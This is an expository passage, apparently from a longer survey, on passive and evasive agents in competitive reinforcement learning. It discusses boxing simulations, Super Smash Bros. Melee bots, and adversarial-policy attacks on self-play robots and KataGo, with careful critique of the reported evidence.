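Yin and colleagues compared nine agents that differed mainly in the opponents they trained against. In *naive self-play*, a boxer always trains against the latest version of its opponent. In *fictitious self-play*, it trains against versions drawn at random from the opponent's whole history. The full method gives each boxer two policies. One learns a best response to the opponent, and the other learns to imitate all the best responses the first has produced so far. During training, a boxer switches between the two, so its opponent faces old tactics as well as new ones.

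The full method also includes a *motion prior*, an extra reward for moving like the recorded boxers. A separate network supplies this reward by classifying each movement as the agent's or a recorded boxer's.

| How the boxer trained | Engagement rate | Landing rate | Wins against naive self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.824 | 0.685 | 76% |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.650 | 0.420 | 62% |
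| Naive self-play | 0.580 | 0.350 | – |
| Full method without motion prior | 0.720 | 0.490 | 32% |
| Against one fixed opponent | 0.495 | 0.231 | 30% |
| Direct joint control with motion prior | 0.465 | 0.285 | 15% |
| Warm-up only | 0.450 | 0.210 | 11% |
| Self-play without warm-up | 0.120 | 0.050 | 5% |
| Direct joint control | 0.315 | 0.142 | 1% |

All the figures come from bouts against the naive self-play boxer. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the win rates are averages over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. The January version described the same win rates as averages over 20 bouts, which could only produce multiples of 5%, so the August description fits the numbers better.

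Yin and colleagues call the boxer that trained against one fixed opponent passive, and say it never discovered how to take the offensive. Yet it was in position to strike for half the bout, only 8.5 percentage points less than the naive self-play boxer. They attribute the naive self-play boxer's own modest rate to cycling, in which it keeps replacing old tactics with new ones and forgets how to deal with the old. The agent without a warm-up engaged far less than either, which they attribute to it rarely receiving any useful reward. It may have been unable to box rather than avoiding fights, and its engagement rate would be low in either case.

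### Engagement is not strength

In 30 of the 36 pairings of these nine agents, the boxer with the higher engagement rate won most of the bouts. The association is strong, but better training could increase both engagement and wins without one causing the other.

Boxers that engaged more and landed more of their blows did not always win more. Without the motion prior, the full method produced a boxer that engaged more than the fictitious self-play boxer (0.720 versus 0.650) and landed a larger share of its blows, but lost about 72% of their bouts. It also lost 68% of its bouts against the naive self-play boxer, the opponent against which it had recorded those higher figures. Yin and colleagues describe it as approaching aggressively, striking erratically and abandoning its guard. The engagement rate is a share of the bout, so a boxer that rushes in and soon falls over can score highly.

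The distance between two boxers is the same for both, so if one backs away throughout a bout, the other's engagement rate falls too. Only the facing condition can give them different rates. A boxer that presses closer than half a metre to its opponent also counts as not engaging. One that stands a metre away and looks straight at its opponent has a perfect score, even if it never raises its hands.

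Something close to this last case happens in training. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of fighters with rewards for facing the opponent, being near it, moving and making contact. The fighters often ended up close together without throwing any coherent blows. Tan and colleagues judged this by watching the fights and did not calculate engagement rates, but fighters like these could score well on engagement rate.

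The landing rate doesn't solve the problem, because a boxer that throws one punch in a whole bout and lands it has a landing rate of 100%. Counting attacks per game, as Yang and colleagues did for their fencers, would help, but the count could mislead if used alone. When Younes and colleagues gave too much weight to imitating individual movements, their fighters punched and kicked while far apart. A convincing case that a boxer is passive would need its distance from the opponent, its number of attacks and some evidence of which boxer kept them apart.

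### Paying boxers to fight

Since nearness alone can produce boxers that stand and stare, the reward has to distinguish between being close and attacking. Yin and colleagues list their reward terms in the January version. For each fist, the term for closeness is

$$e^{-d}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.8)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the fist to the opponent's torso in metres and $s$ is the fist's speed towards it in metres per second. The second factor works like a gate, and they added it to prevent "passive exploitation" of the reward. A fist 30 centimetres from the target and moving towards it at 1 metre per second scores 0.74 × 0.88, or about 0.65. A motionless fist in the same place scores about 0.0002.

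The reward for hits has a similar safeguard. Yin and colleagues warn that simple contact rewards often teach agents to push, lean on or bump into each other. They therefore count a hit only if the fist is moving towards the opponent faster than 1 metre per second relative to the boxer's own torso, so a boxer earns no reward for walking into the opponent with outstretched arms.

The other weights also favour fighting. Facing the opponent perfectly earns 1.2 points per step, even from a safe distance, but a hit earns 50, about as much as 42 steps of facing, which take less than a second. Taking a hit subtracts only 8. If two boxers land one blow each with equal force, both gain a net 42 points from the exchange, whereas a reward of damage dealt minus damage taken would give both 0. This net gain gives a beginner a reason to keep practising.

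Tan and colleagues instead rewarded only hits and knockdowns. They also ended the bout early if the fighters stayed far apart, so the fighters could earn no more reward. They report that their fighters learned varied strikes, footwork and counterattacks, though the evidence is again visual. The fighters also had a library of movements learned from two hours of recorded combat, so even random choices at the start of training usually produced plausible fighting moves.

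### Passive against whom?

A boxer may be passive against one opponent and not another. Younes and colleagues saw this when they matched fighters trained on different recordings, such as a boxer against a Qwankido fighter. Both still approached, faced each other and kept their guard up, but they attacked less. The researchers attribute this to agents learning to attack in response to their opponent's actions, since an unfamiliar opponent may never give the cue.

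This complicates the comparison between the supposedly passive boxer and the naive self-play boxer. The passive boxer faced an opponent it had not trained against, while the naive self-play boxer faced its own kind. Unfamiliarity could explain some of the small gap between their engagement rates. Tests against several opponents would settle this, but Yin and colleagues report engagement against only one. Other boxing projects don't settle it either. Rho and colleagues and *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023) both tested their boxers against earlier versions of themselves and looked at match results.

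The passive boxer lost 84% of its bouts against the full method's boxer, so a best response would beat it at least that often. But the full method's boxer was not an exploiter, and it was better at landing blows. The 84% could therefore reflect a general difference in skill, and it doesn't show that the winner benefited from its opponent's passivity.

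## Evasion in Super Smash Bros. Melee bots

Yin and colleagues' passive boxer lost to a better boxer, but nobody looked for the best way to beat it. In *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a human player found that crouching and waiting could beat a very strong bot. The game also has a rare example of an agent that its developers made evasive on purpose.

Nintendo released *Melee* in 2001. Two characters fight on a stage surrounded by empty space, and each tries to knock the other out of bounds. Each hit a character takes adds to its damage and makes later hits send it farther. A character that goes out of bounds loses a life and reappears in the middle of the stage. In tournaments, the first player to lose four lives loses the game.

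A character also loses a life if it falls off the stage without being hit, so a patient player can use the edges against an opponent. Good players practise *edge-guarding*, which means stopping an opponent who has left the stage from getting back. An opponent who attacks carelessly near the edge may also fall off on their own.

### The "Untouchable" agent

Parr and colleagues built their evasive agent as a university class project. It played the quick character Fox against Marth, whose sword gives him a longer reach, on a flat stage. The agent had only five actions: do nothing, dodge left, dodge right, dodge on the spot, or use Fox's "shine", a fast move that works like a shield and pushes opponents away. It could not walk up to Marth or use Fox's other attacks, so its passivity came partly from the limited actions it was given.

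The agent earned 1/60 of a point for every frame in which it stood still and had taken no damage, or one point per second at the game's 60 frames per second. It earned nothing while dodging or shining, which discouraged it from using those moves constantly. The first hit ended the match, so the agent could earn no further reward.

Under this reward, the best policy is to stand still until an attack is coming and then avoid it. One of the four algorithms that Parr and colleagues tried learned only to stand still, and it collected about two seconds of reward before Marth hit it. Parr and colleagues think it got stuck because standing still is the only way to gain reward in the short term. The other three algorithms learned to dodge, and the best agent survived a full minute unhurt 74.6% of the time.

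Fifty machines running the game in parallel produced a month of play in eight hours. The agent faced the toughest built-in fighter in 70% of training matches and the eight easier levels in the rest. Parr and colleagues mixed the levels to stop it from learning the habits of a single opponent, but they say it still overfitted to the toughest one. They would have preferred to train it against professionals. They never tested it against a person or an opponent that adapts, so the 74.6% describes its success against a script it had faced in most of its training matches.

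An adaptive opponent would probably do much better than the built-in fighter. Every training match ended at the first hit, so the agent never learned what to do once a hit had left it damaged and perhaps off the stage. Even the built-in fighter would land a hit eventually. If the agent's chance of surviving each minute unhurt stayed at 74.6%, it would get through eight minutes, a common time limit for a match, only about one time in ten.

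### Luring the built-in fighter over the edge

Firoiu and colleagues also began with the built-in fighter, but they rewarded their agents for winning. An agent gained 1 point for a knockout and lost 1 for losing a life, plus a small reward for damage dealt minus damage taken. They tried two learning algorithms. *Q-learning* estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the agent mostly chooses among the actions with the highest estimates. An *actor-critic* method adjusts the probability of each action directly, depending on whether the result was better or worse than a second network predicted. Both kinds of agent learned to beat the built-in fighter and reached similar rewards within a day.

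The actor-critic agents won by attacking and counterattacking much as people do. The Q-learning agents won by consistently going to the edge of the stage and letting the built-in fighter try a combination of two attacks. The first attack hit, which slightly reduced the agent's reward. The second missed, and the built-in fighter fell to its death, which gave the agent a full point.

The edge trick is an evasive policy that works extremely well against one opponent. It depends on the opponent making the same mistake every time, and a human player would presumably stop making it after a fall or two. Firoiu and colleagues attribute the weakness of agents trained against this opponent to its generally poor play, not only to the edge trick.

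The Q-learning agents also did badly in self-play and against other networks that were still learning. Firoiu and colleagues suspect this happened because the agent's estimates of future reward go out of date whenever the opponent's policy changes. They relied on the actor-critic method for self-play.

### Ten professionals and one crouching player

The self-play bot played as Captain Falcon against old copies of itself, always on the same stage. After a week, Firoiu, a mid-level player, found it hard to beat with conventional tactics. After a second week, the researchers took it to two major tournaments and let it play any willing professional.

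The bot played ten ranked players. It took four lives from S2J, then ranked 16th, and lost two. It led Zhu 4–1, Gravy 8–5, Darkrain 12–5 and Redd 12–8. The closest results were against Crush, at 3–2, and Mafia, at 4–3. Altogether it took 65 lives and lost 36. Some sessions lasted no more than one game, so the individual scores are weak evidence, but a lead over all ten players is hard to attribute to luck.

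The bot won without keeping away from its opponents. Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp* (2017) describes it following opponents off the stage to stomp on them, whereas a human would usually stay safely on the stage and let them fall. It also favored a slow, powerful attack that people seldom use in tournaments because it leaves them exposed for too long.

One player crouched at the edge of the stage, and the bot stopped attacking and fell off. Quartz adds that the player was a professional and that no professional beat the bot consistently. Neither account reports how many times anyone repeated the trick. If it worked every time, a player could win a game 4–0 without landing a hit.

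The player waited at the edge while the bot needlessly lost a life, which is roughly what the Q-learning agents did against the built-in fighter. There is no sign that the bot had learned to play evasively in general.

Firoiu and colleagues hypothesize that the bot's training lacked variety, because it had only played old copies of itself and none of them had behaved this way. That seems plausible. A copy trying to win has little reason to crouch at the edge, so the bot would have had little practice approaching an opponent who does.

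But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because every human opponent was unfamiliar. The bot reacted in 33 milliseconds and people need more than 200, so the opponents it trained against reacted about six times faster than anyone it met at the tournaments. It still coped with these slower players, but failed against one who crouched. Firoiu and colleagues did not investigate why. They could have added a crouching opponent to the training pool, changed nothing else, and checked whether the fault disappeared.

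### Whether the fix worked

Instead, they trained a separate network for each of six popular characters, including Captain Falcon, and had the networks play one another for several days. Firoiu found the new networks challenging to play against, and they did not show the old bot's strange behaviour. The researchers suspect this was because playing different opponents made training less predictable.

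Firoiu and colleagues then used the six networks as a fixed set of opponents for training later ones. None of the later networks found a degenerate counter-strategy, meaning a simple trick that beats the opponent without playing the game well, so the researchers tentatively declared the weakness resolved.

The result is still some evidence that the six networks did not share a flaw as obvious as the built-in fighter's. Reinforcement learning can find such flaws in a fixed opponent, as the Q-learning agents showed by luring the built-in fighter over the edge, so a later network might well have found one if the six had shared it.

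However, the original bot played against old copies of itself for two weeks, and it never learned to exploit them by crouching, though many of them presumably had the same fault. A person had to find that trick, so the fact that later training runs didn't find another is weak evidence that no other exists.

Each of the later networks also trained against all six opponents, so a trick that worked on only one would have done little for its average reward. Suppose a trick gains 1 point against one network and loses 0.3 points against each of the other five. The total change is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a network that used it against everyone would score worse, even though the trick exposes a serious weakness in one opponent. When the researchers measured how long new networks took to train, they counted a network as trained once it broke even against the set, which took 26 to 53 hours from scratch.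 A network can break even by playing competently, without finding such a trick.

A dedicated search for similar faults would involve freezing one of the six networks, training several exploiters against it alone, and inviting good players to try whatever they liked. The researchers report no such search and no tournament results for the six networks. The crouching fault seems to be gone, but the evidence that nothing similar replaced it is much weaker.

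### Bots with human reaction times

The bot's reaction speed makes its record against professionals harder to interpret. Firoiu and colleagues chose Captain Falcon partly because his slow attacks make quick reactions less useful, but reacting six times faster than a human is still a large advantage. They put human reaction time at more than 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames. When they delayed their agents' actions, performance fell sharply at a delay of around 6 to 10 frames, which is still shorter than human reaction time.

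Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) addressed this problem in *At Human Speed* by adding a network that predicts the game state when the chosen action will take effect, so that the agent can respond to where its opponent is about to be. They trained the agents by self-play and then matched them against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

The agent won three games and lost five with a delay of 200 milliseconds, and won two and lost five with a delay of 233 milliseconds. A version without the prediction network lost all six of its games at 200 milliseconds.

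The 2017 bot had come out ahead of S2J and Zhu, who were both ranked above Professor Pro, so fast reactions probably contributed to its success. The comparison is loose because the later agents also used a different training algorithm and faced a different player. Firoiu and colleagues do not mention crouching or any other unusual tactic in the 2018 games. Professor Pro could win by ordinary means, so he may have had no reason to try one.

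### Bots that start from human play

Newer *Melee* bots begin by imitating people. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, which Firoiu wrote as vladfi1, describes a successor to the 2017 bot he had nicknamed Phillip. The new bot first learns to copy human play from recorded matches, then improves through self-play. Firoiu says this makes it play much more like a human.

Imitation should help with the problem that Firoiu and colleagues identified in 2017, because recorded matches contain many more styles of play than one bot's old copies do. It may not help much with the crouching trick. The players in those matches are trying to beat other people, so a tactic that works only against a bot will rarely appear.

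Bots trained by imitation also handle rare decisions poorly, including some at the edge of the stage. AlphaNeural's *Behavior-cloned Super Smash Bros. Melee bots trained on human Slippi* describes bots that learn only by imitation and lists edge-guarding and getting back to the stage among their weaknesses. The bots don't consistently pursue opponents off the stage or vary their own route back as skilled players do. Both behaviors appear in the training data, but the bots choose uncommon options less often than they should.

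The strongest recent results come from Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*. They trained two bots, one smaller and one larger, on about 840,000 ranked human matches, then improved them by reinforcement learning, mostly in self-play. The smaller bot was better. It won 240 of 244 games against fourteen versions of Slippi-AI. In each game, both bots played the same character, chosen from those the Slippi-AI version was meant to play.

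Those opponents acted with a delay of 350 or 400 milliseconds, while Faynt had no added delay. But Faynt also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI without the delay, 61 of them without losing a life.

Janati and colleagues also tested Faynt against seven of the old Phillip bots, which have no added delay either, and Faynt won all 238 games. One of the seven is named FalconFalconBF and chooses an action every two frames. This matches the 2017 set-up of Captain Falcon against Captain Falcon on the Battlefield stage, so it is probably the tournament bot or a closely related bot. Faynt won all 34 of its games against FalconFalconBF.

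### Rewards that discourage hanging back

Faynt's reinforcement learning used a reward that Firoiu had developed for Slippi-AI, and several of its terms discourage evasion. Dividing each by the reward for one point of damage shows how much they matter:

| Event | Change in reward | Same as |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a life | −1 | taking 100 points of damage |
| Spending one second far off the stage | −0.1 | taking 10 points |
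| Grabbing the ledge while a vulnerable opponent is on the stage side of it | −0.02 | taking 2 points |
| Moving 10 units of distance towards the opponent | +0.01 | dealing 1 point |

The reward remained zero-sum. Training games had no time limit, so a bot could never gain by taking the lead and running down the clock.

Faynt's test matches show no sign of the stand-offs seen among the fencers. In the main test, two Faynt bots each played 1,312 games against Slippi-AI, and all 2,624 games ended with a player losing a fourth life. Earlier versions, tested before reinforcement learning, averaged about three minutes per game under an eight-minute limit. Janati and colleagues did not train a bot without the extra reward terms, so it is unknown how much those terms contributed.

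The reward terms could even leave a bot less prepared for a passive opponent. In self-play the same terms apply to both sides, so a bot that learns not to hang on the ledge or keep its distance also stops giving its training partner practice against those tactics. The effect may be small, since the penalty for 50 ledge grabs only equals the penalty for losing one life, and a bot that could reliably take lives by staying at the ledge would still gain reward overall. The human recordings also give Faynt some experience of cautious players before self-play begins.

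Self-play made the smaller bot more predictable. Janati and colleagues used a penalty to keep it close to its human-like starting policy, then sharply reduced that penalty for the final stage of training. The bot became much stronger, and its *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are, fell from 0.74 to 0.33. Predictability doesn't necessarily make a bot exploitable, because in many situations one action is clearly best. But when a bot varies its play less, its training partner faces fewer kinds of opponent, which is the condition Firoiu and colleagues blamed in 2017.

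In Faynt, Janati and colleagues also counted how often the bots lost a life with 50% damage or less. Such early losses can come from good edge-guarding by the opponent or from the bot falling off the stage. Extra training on wins by highly ranked players, combined with learning from the larger bot, reduced these early losses from 20.9% to 13.5% of the smaller bot's lost lives. The count does not separate falls from edge-guarding, and it covers the versions before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the final bot still loses lives needlessly.

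### Whether simple tactics still work

Faynt would almost certainly beat the 2017 bot on any average measure, but it is unknown how well Faynt would handle a player who crouches at the edge or *camps* (stays somewhere safe and waits for the opponent to come). All its opponents were bots with fixed policies. Janati and colleagues report no games against people, and they did not train an exploiter. They also used some of the Slippi-AI versions to choose among their own training runs, so part of the main test used opponents that had already influenced which bot they chose.

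There is also little evidence of how Slippi-AI performs against people. vladfi1 has let viewers of his video stream play against it and links to a recording of one player, Aklo, doing so, but he gives no scores and doesn't mention camping. He was at first reluctant to release trained bots in case people used them in online matches. The rules of Slippi Online, where most of the recorded matches took place, prohibit bots, so thousands of players can't try their tricks on one there.

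The obvious next test would be to freeze Faynt and train an exploiter against it. Anyone with the game and enough computing power can do this without the online service, because Janati and colleagues have published the bot's trained networks for offline research. A simpler first step would be to play the bot against a script that walks to the edge and crouches.

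## How an adaptive opponent finds and uses the weakness

Faynt would use the same policy in its thousandth game against an opponent as in its first, however badly the games in between had gone. An exploiter depends on the policy staying fixed. To train one, a researcher copies the policy and switches off the copy's learning. A new agent then plays the copy repeatedly, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the new agent until it stops improving.

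### Treating the opponent as part of the environment

What happens next in a two-player game depends on both players. Write $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the probability that the game moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ when the exploiter takes action $a$ and the frozen policy $\pi$ takes action $b$. The exploiter doesn't control $b$, but in any given situation $\pi$ picks it with the same probabilities every time. So $b$ can be averaged out:

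$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The left-hand side contains only the exploiter's own action, so the game has become a single-player one with fixed rules that include the opponent's habits. The reward can be averaged in the same way. Rho and colleagues replace the sum with an integral for robots whose movements vary continuously. They describe self-play as a series of such single-player problems, because the rules change whenever the opponent learns.

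Suppose a passive boxer stands three steps from the ropes. Each time its opponent steps forward, it backs away with probability 0.9 and stands its ground, within reach, with probability 0.1. The probability that three steps forward put it against the ropes is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Otherwise, it has stood its ground at least once and let the opponent come within reach. Either way, the opponent gets a chance to hit it. A boxer that was still learning might start to circle away after losing a few bouts like this, but a frozen one will keep backing into the ropes just as often.

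The programming is simple too. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated replication of the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, wraps a two-player game in a few lines of code. The wrapper takes the exploiter's action, computes the frozen policy's action, passes both to the game and returns only the exploiter's observation and reward. Any standard single-agent algorithm can then train the exploiter.

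### Why exploiting costs less than learning the game

An exploiter faces a frozen opponent, so it needs only one good response. If someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. The exploiter doesn't have to learn a mix of moves that is safe against everyone, because a frozen opponent won't start playing scissors more often. It can also ignore any situation that this opponent's play never allows.

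Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, give an example from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. Their program, Solly, won 48 of 100 hands against elite human players in a small two-player version. It won 44% of 1,000 hands against an exploiter trained against it for a million steps. The exploiter's network had three layers of 64 units, and one with layers four times as large did no better. Dewey and colleagues explain that a small network is enough because the opponent is fixed.

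Solly also became harder to exploit as it trained. In a three-player version, exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against Solly much later in training. So self-play removed some but not all of its weaknesses there.

Training an exploiter can take little compute, but the exploiter still has to win occasionally. If it loses every game to a strong policy, it gets the same reward whatever it does, a problem that new agents also had in Pommerman. Researchers address this by starting the exploiter against weaker versions of its target or by giving it a shaped reward.

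### Runners, goalkeepers and wrestlers

In the best-known experiments, Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play. The experiments used four contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line that a blocker defends, and Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

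OpenAI's robots had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could play its victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's network weights. It earned a reward only for winning and a penalty only for losing or drawing.

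The 3% covers only one training run. Gleave and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the best of five runs against each victim. Even so, the attack took far less training than its victims had.

Gleave and colleagues give these win rates for three of the contests, each against the victim with the middling result:

| Contest | Victim | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversary wins |
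|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

Like the blocker, the adversarial goalkeeper never stands up. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes the goalkeeper dropping to the ground and wiggling its legs while the kicker dances sideways, stamps its feet and falls over. But the kicker was already unreliable. Goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30% to 50% of the time in this contest, compared with less than 1% for similar opponents in You Shall Not Pass and sumo.

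A sumo wrestler loses if it falls over, so an adversary can't win by lying down. Instead it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts. The other two coped better, and the adversary won 62% and 45% of its bouts against them, less often than ordinary wrestlers did.

A rule change may have helped the kneeling wrestler. OpenAI's version of sumo counted a bout as a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that attacks without contact could succeed. The victims had therefore trained under a rule that penalized untouched falls less.

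The replication got similar results in You Shall Not Pass, where its attacker won 71% of games. Its sumo attackers also learned to kneel, but they won most of their games against only one of the three victims, and 12% and 36% against the other two. Kneeling seems to work well against only some of OpenAI's wrestlers.

### What blinding the victim shows

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to its opponent without changing its network. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner did much worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversarial one.

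| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that can see | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded runner | 78% | 1% |

The runner's network and the adversary are the same in both rows of the last column. If the adversary had won by getting in the way, a runner that couldn't see it should have collided with it at least as often. The runner that couldn't see it reached the line 99% of the time, so the seeing runner must have been losing because of how it reacted to seeing its opponent.

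Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the victims' losses, since the lifeless blocker was also unfamiliar and almost never won. Gleave and colleagues also measured how far the activity inside the victims' networks departed from its pattern against ordinary opponents. The adversary caused the largest departure. An opponent moving at random caused one nearly as large, but was far less effective against the victims in You Shall Not Pass and sumo.

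The results also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the four policies can't be consistently ranked from best to worst. The adversary beats the seeing runner, the seeing runner beats the ordinary blocker (though only 53% of the time), the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the adversary.

The evidence from blinding is strongest in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues found a similar trend in other contests, but in the replication blinding helped only in this one, where the runner again won 99% of the time. The replication paper attributes the difference to how the victim was blinded. Some of the robots observe their opponent's position relative to their own, so holding that value constant makes the opponent appear to follow them around. The replication held it constant, but the paper says Gleave and colleagues probably adjusted it as the victim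 moved.

### Ants, and exploiters that fail

The attack worked badly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe, and an ant's position takes 15 numbers to describe, while a humanoid's takes 24. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. An ant has four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so it may recover from mistakes that would make a humanoid fall.

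The ant attackers in the replication hardly moved and seemed to be stalling. Their victims won 60% to 69% of games against them, roughly the same as against ants that exerted no force. Exploiters are also trained by reinforcement learning, so they can become passive just as other agents can.

Later work has tried to guide exploiters better. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to write the exploiter's shaped reward. In humanoid sumo, the reward for an exploiter that has not yet won puts 70% of the weight on staying upright and 30% on combat. The weight shifts towards combat as the exploiter's win rate rises, and the largest combat term is a penalty for distance. This resembles the warm-up that Huang and colleagues gave their animals.

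### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by training the runner in You Shall Not Pass against the adversary that beat it. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. Another runner, trained for 20 million steps with half its games against each opponent, kept most of that ability, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

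Then they froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had. In the slides, a new adversary beats the retrained runner 88% of the time and the original runner, which it had not trained against, 76% of the time.

The new adversaries had to win differently. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runners were meaningfully more robust. That is fair if it means they were harder to confuse, since tripping a runner is a sensible way to stop it. But the retrained runners lost as often as before, and a developer who had tested them only against the first adversary would have thought the problem almost solved.

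Gleave also points out that these failures would be hard to find by hand, because the adversaries don't look like challenging opponents. A person testing the runner would probably try stronger blockers and might never think of one that lies down.

### Strength did not remove the weakness

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tested whether KataGo, a much stronger program than OpenAI's simulated wrestlers, still had weaknesses that an adversary could find with little computation. The researchers' first adversary played against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing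 too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before it. Searching longer helped only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The second attack took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, much more than the first. This was less computing than KataGo's own training required, but far more than a hobbyist's eight-hour run.

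### People as exploiters

People adapt too, and they need far fewer games. One of the Go researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He was copying an exploit that a machine had found, but the player who crouched at the edge in *Melee* found one himself.

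Without such a trick, an opponent may need more than a few games to find and use the weakness. Rho and colleagues had four people play five games each against their ant-shaped sumo wrestler, and the people won two of the 20 games.

The Fencing Game examines more carefully how people improve against a frozen policy. Yang, Habibi and colleagues ran 20-second games in which people attacked and a real robot defended. In their first study, 16 people played five games against each of four learned defenders. The researchers expected players to improve within five games and planned to disrupt that improvement by switching defenders. But the players' average scores did not rise significantly against any of the four, and most players stayed well below the best player's average.

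Players whose scores varied more from game to game had higher average and best scores. Yang and colleagues also found that the five players with the highest best scores varied their sword movements and speed at least 29% more than the five with the lowest. The researchers conclude that people who keep exploring new strategies do better in the long run.

That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if exploration had no effect. A player who occasionally scores 700 will have a high best score, a raised average and a large spread, whatever led to the 700. The movement data are better evidence because they don't depend on scores in the same way. But good players may vary their attacks because they are skilled enough to have several that work.

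In the second study, ten of the same people played ten games against each of two defenders. One was a learned policy from the first study, and the other followed the hand-written rule later used to test the 70 simulated attackers. People can move slightly faster than the robot, so unlike the simulated attackers, they have a chance against the rule.

| | Rule-based defender | Learned defender |
|---|---|---|
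| Average human score | 383.5 | 349.1 |
| Best human score | 929 | 744 |
| Average improvement per game | 30.0 | 15.7 |
| First game, from the fitted line | 249 | 278 |
| Tenth game, from the fitted line | 519 | 420 |

Yang and colleagues report the first three rows. The last two follow from them, because a fitted straight line passes through the average score at the midpoint of the ten games. By this estimate, the learned defender was slightly easier to score against than the rule at first, became harder around the third game, and was clearly harder by the end. The ten-game test therefore favoured the learned policy, although a test of one or two games per person would have favoured the rule.

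However, the ten players had already played five games against the learned defender in the first study and none against the rule-based one. That practice could explain both the better start and the slower improvement. The players' comments fit the researchers' interpretation somewhat better. Four of the ten called the rule-based defender repetitive or predictable, and seven thought the learned one was more intelligent.

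Five players called the learned robot "defensive", but defending was its job in this game, so their description doesn't show that it was passive in the sense that matters for boxers. Ten 20-second games add up to little more than three minutes of practice, so neither defender faced anything like a trained exploiter.

### What carries over to passive agents

Most of the victims in these experiments, like the runner, were actively pursuing a goal. The kicker went for the ball. The sumo wrestlers fell over while attacking an opponent that knelt and waited, so the more passive side won. We therefore learn more from these experiments about how an unusual, inactive-looking opponent can defeat an active agent than about how an active opponent defeats a passive one.

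The formula for $\tilde{P}$ holds for any frozen policy, including a passive one, but the win rates do not carry over to passive agents. In the Fencing Game, no exploiter could take a point from an attacker that never attacks, however long the exploiter trained. Where the rules let an opponent punish avoidance, the exploiter might still struggle to learn how, because it has little contact to learn from when the agent keeps its distance.

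The losses may also have a different cause. The adversarial blocker won by confusing the runner, but an exploiter might beat a passive boxer through ordinary good boxing, by backing it into a corner and hitting it. Blinding the boxer to its opponent could help distinguish these causes. If the boxer then lost less often, seeing the exploiter must have been causing its mistakes. If it lost more often, the exploiter was probably winning by fighting well.

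In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) come closest to connecting passivity with exploiter training. They trained 20 policies, five with each of four methods, to play *Footsies*, a simplified fighting game in which a player wins the round by landing one special attack. As the policies improved, they relied more on reacting and became less likely to attack an opponent who stood still. If nobody has won after nearly four and a half minutes, the game is a draw and both sides score 0.

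McDonald and colleagues then trained three exploiters against each frozen policy. Policies from all four methods had low win rates against these exploiters, so becoming more skilled and cautious had not made them safe. Prioritised fictitious self-play trains a policy against its past versions, favouring those that beat the current one. EMAgnet keeps a policy close to a running average of its earlier versions. Policies trained by prioritised fictitious self-play won and drew more often against their exploiters than those trained by EMAgnet, but the differences were only just statistically significant, and neither method differed significantly from the other two.

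The researchers think that waiting for the opponent may make a policy less exploitable. Reaction time gives some reason to believe them, because a player who can answer every attack in time gives up little by letting the opponent go first. Actions in their normal set-up take effect eight frames (0.13 seconds) after the policy chooses them. When the researchers removed this delay, play collapsed into purely reactive strategies.

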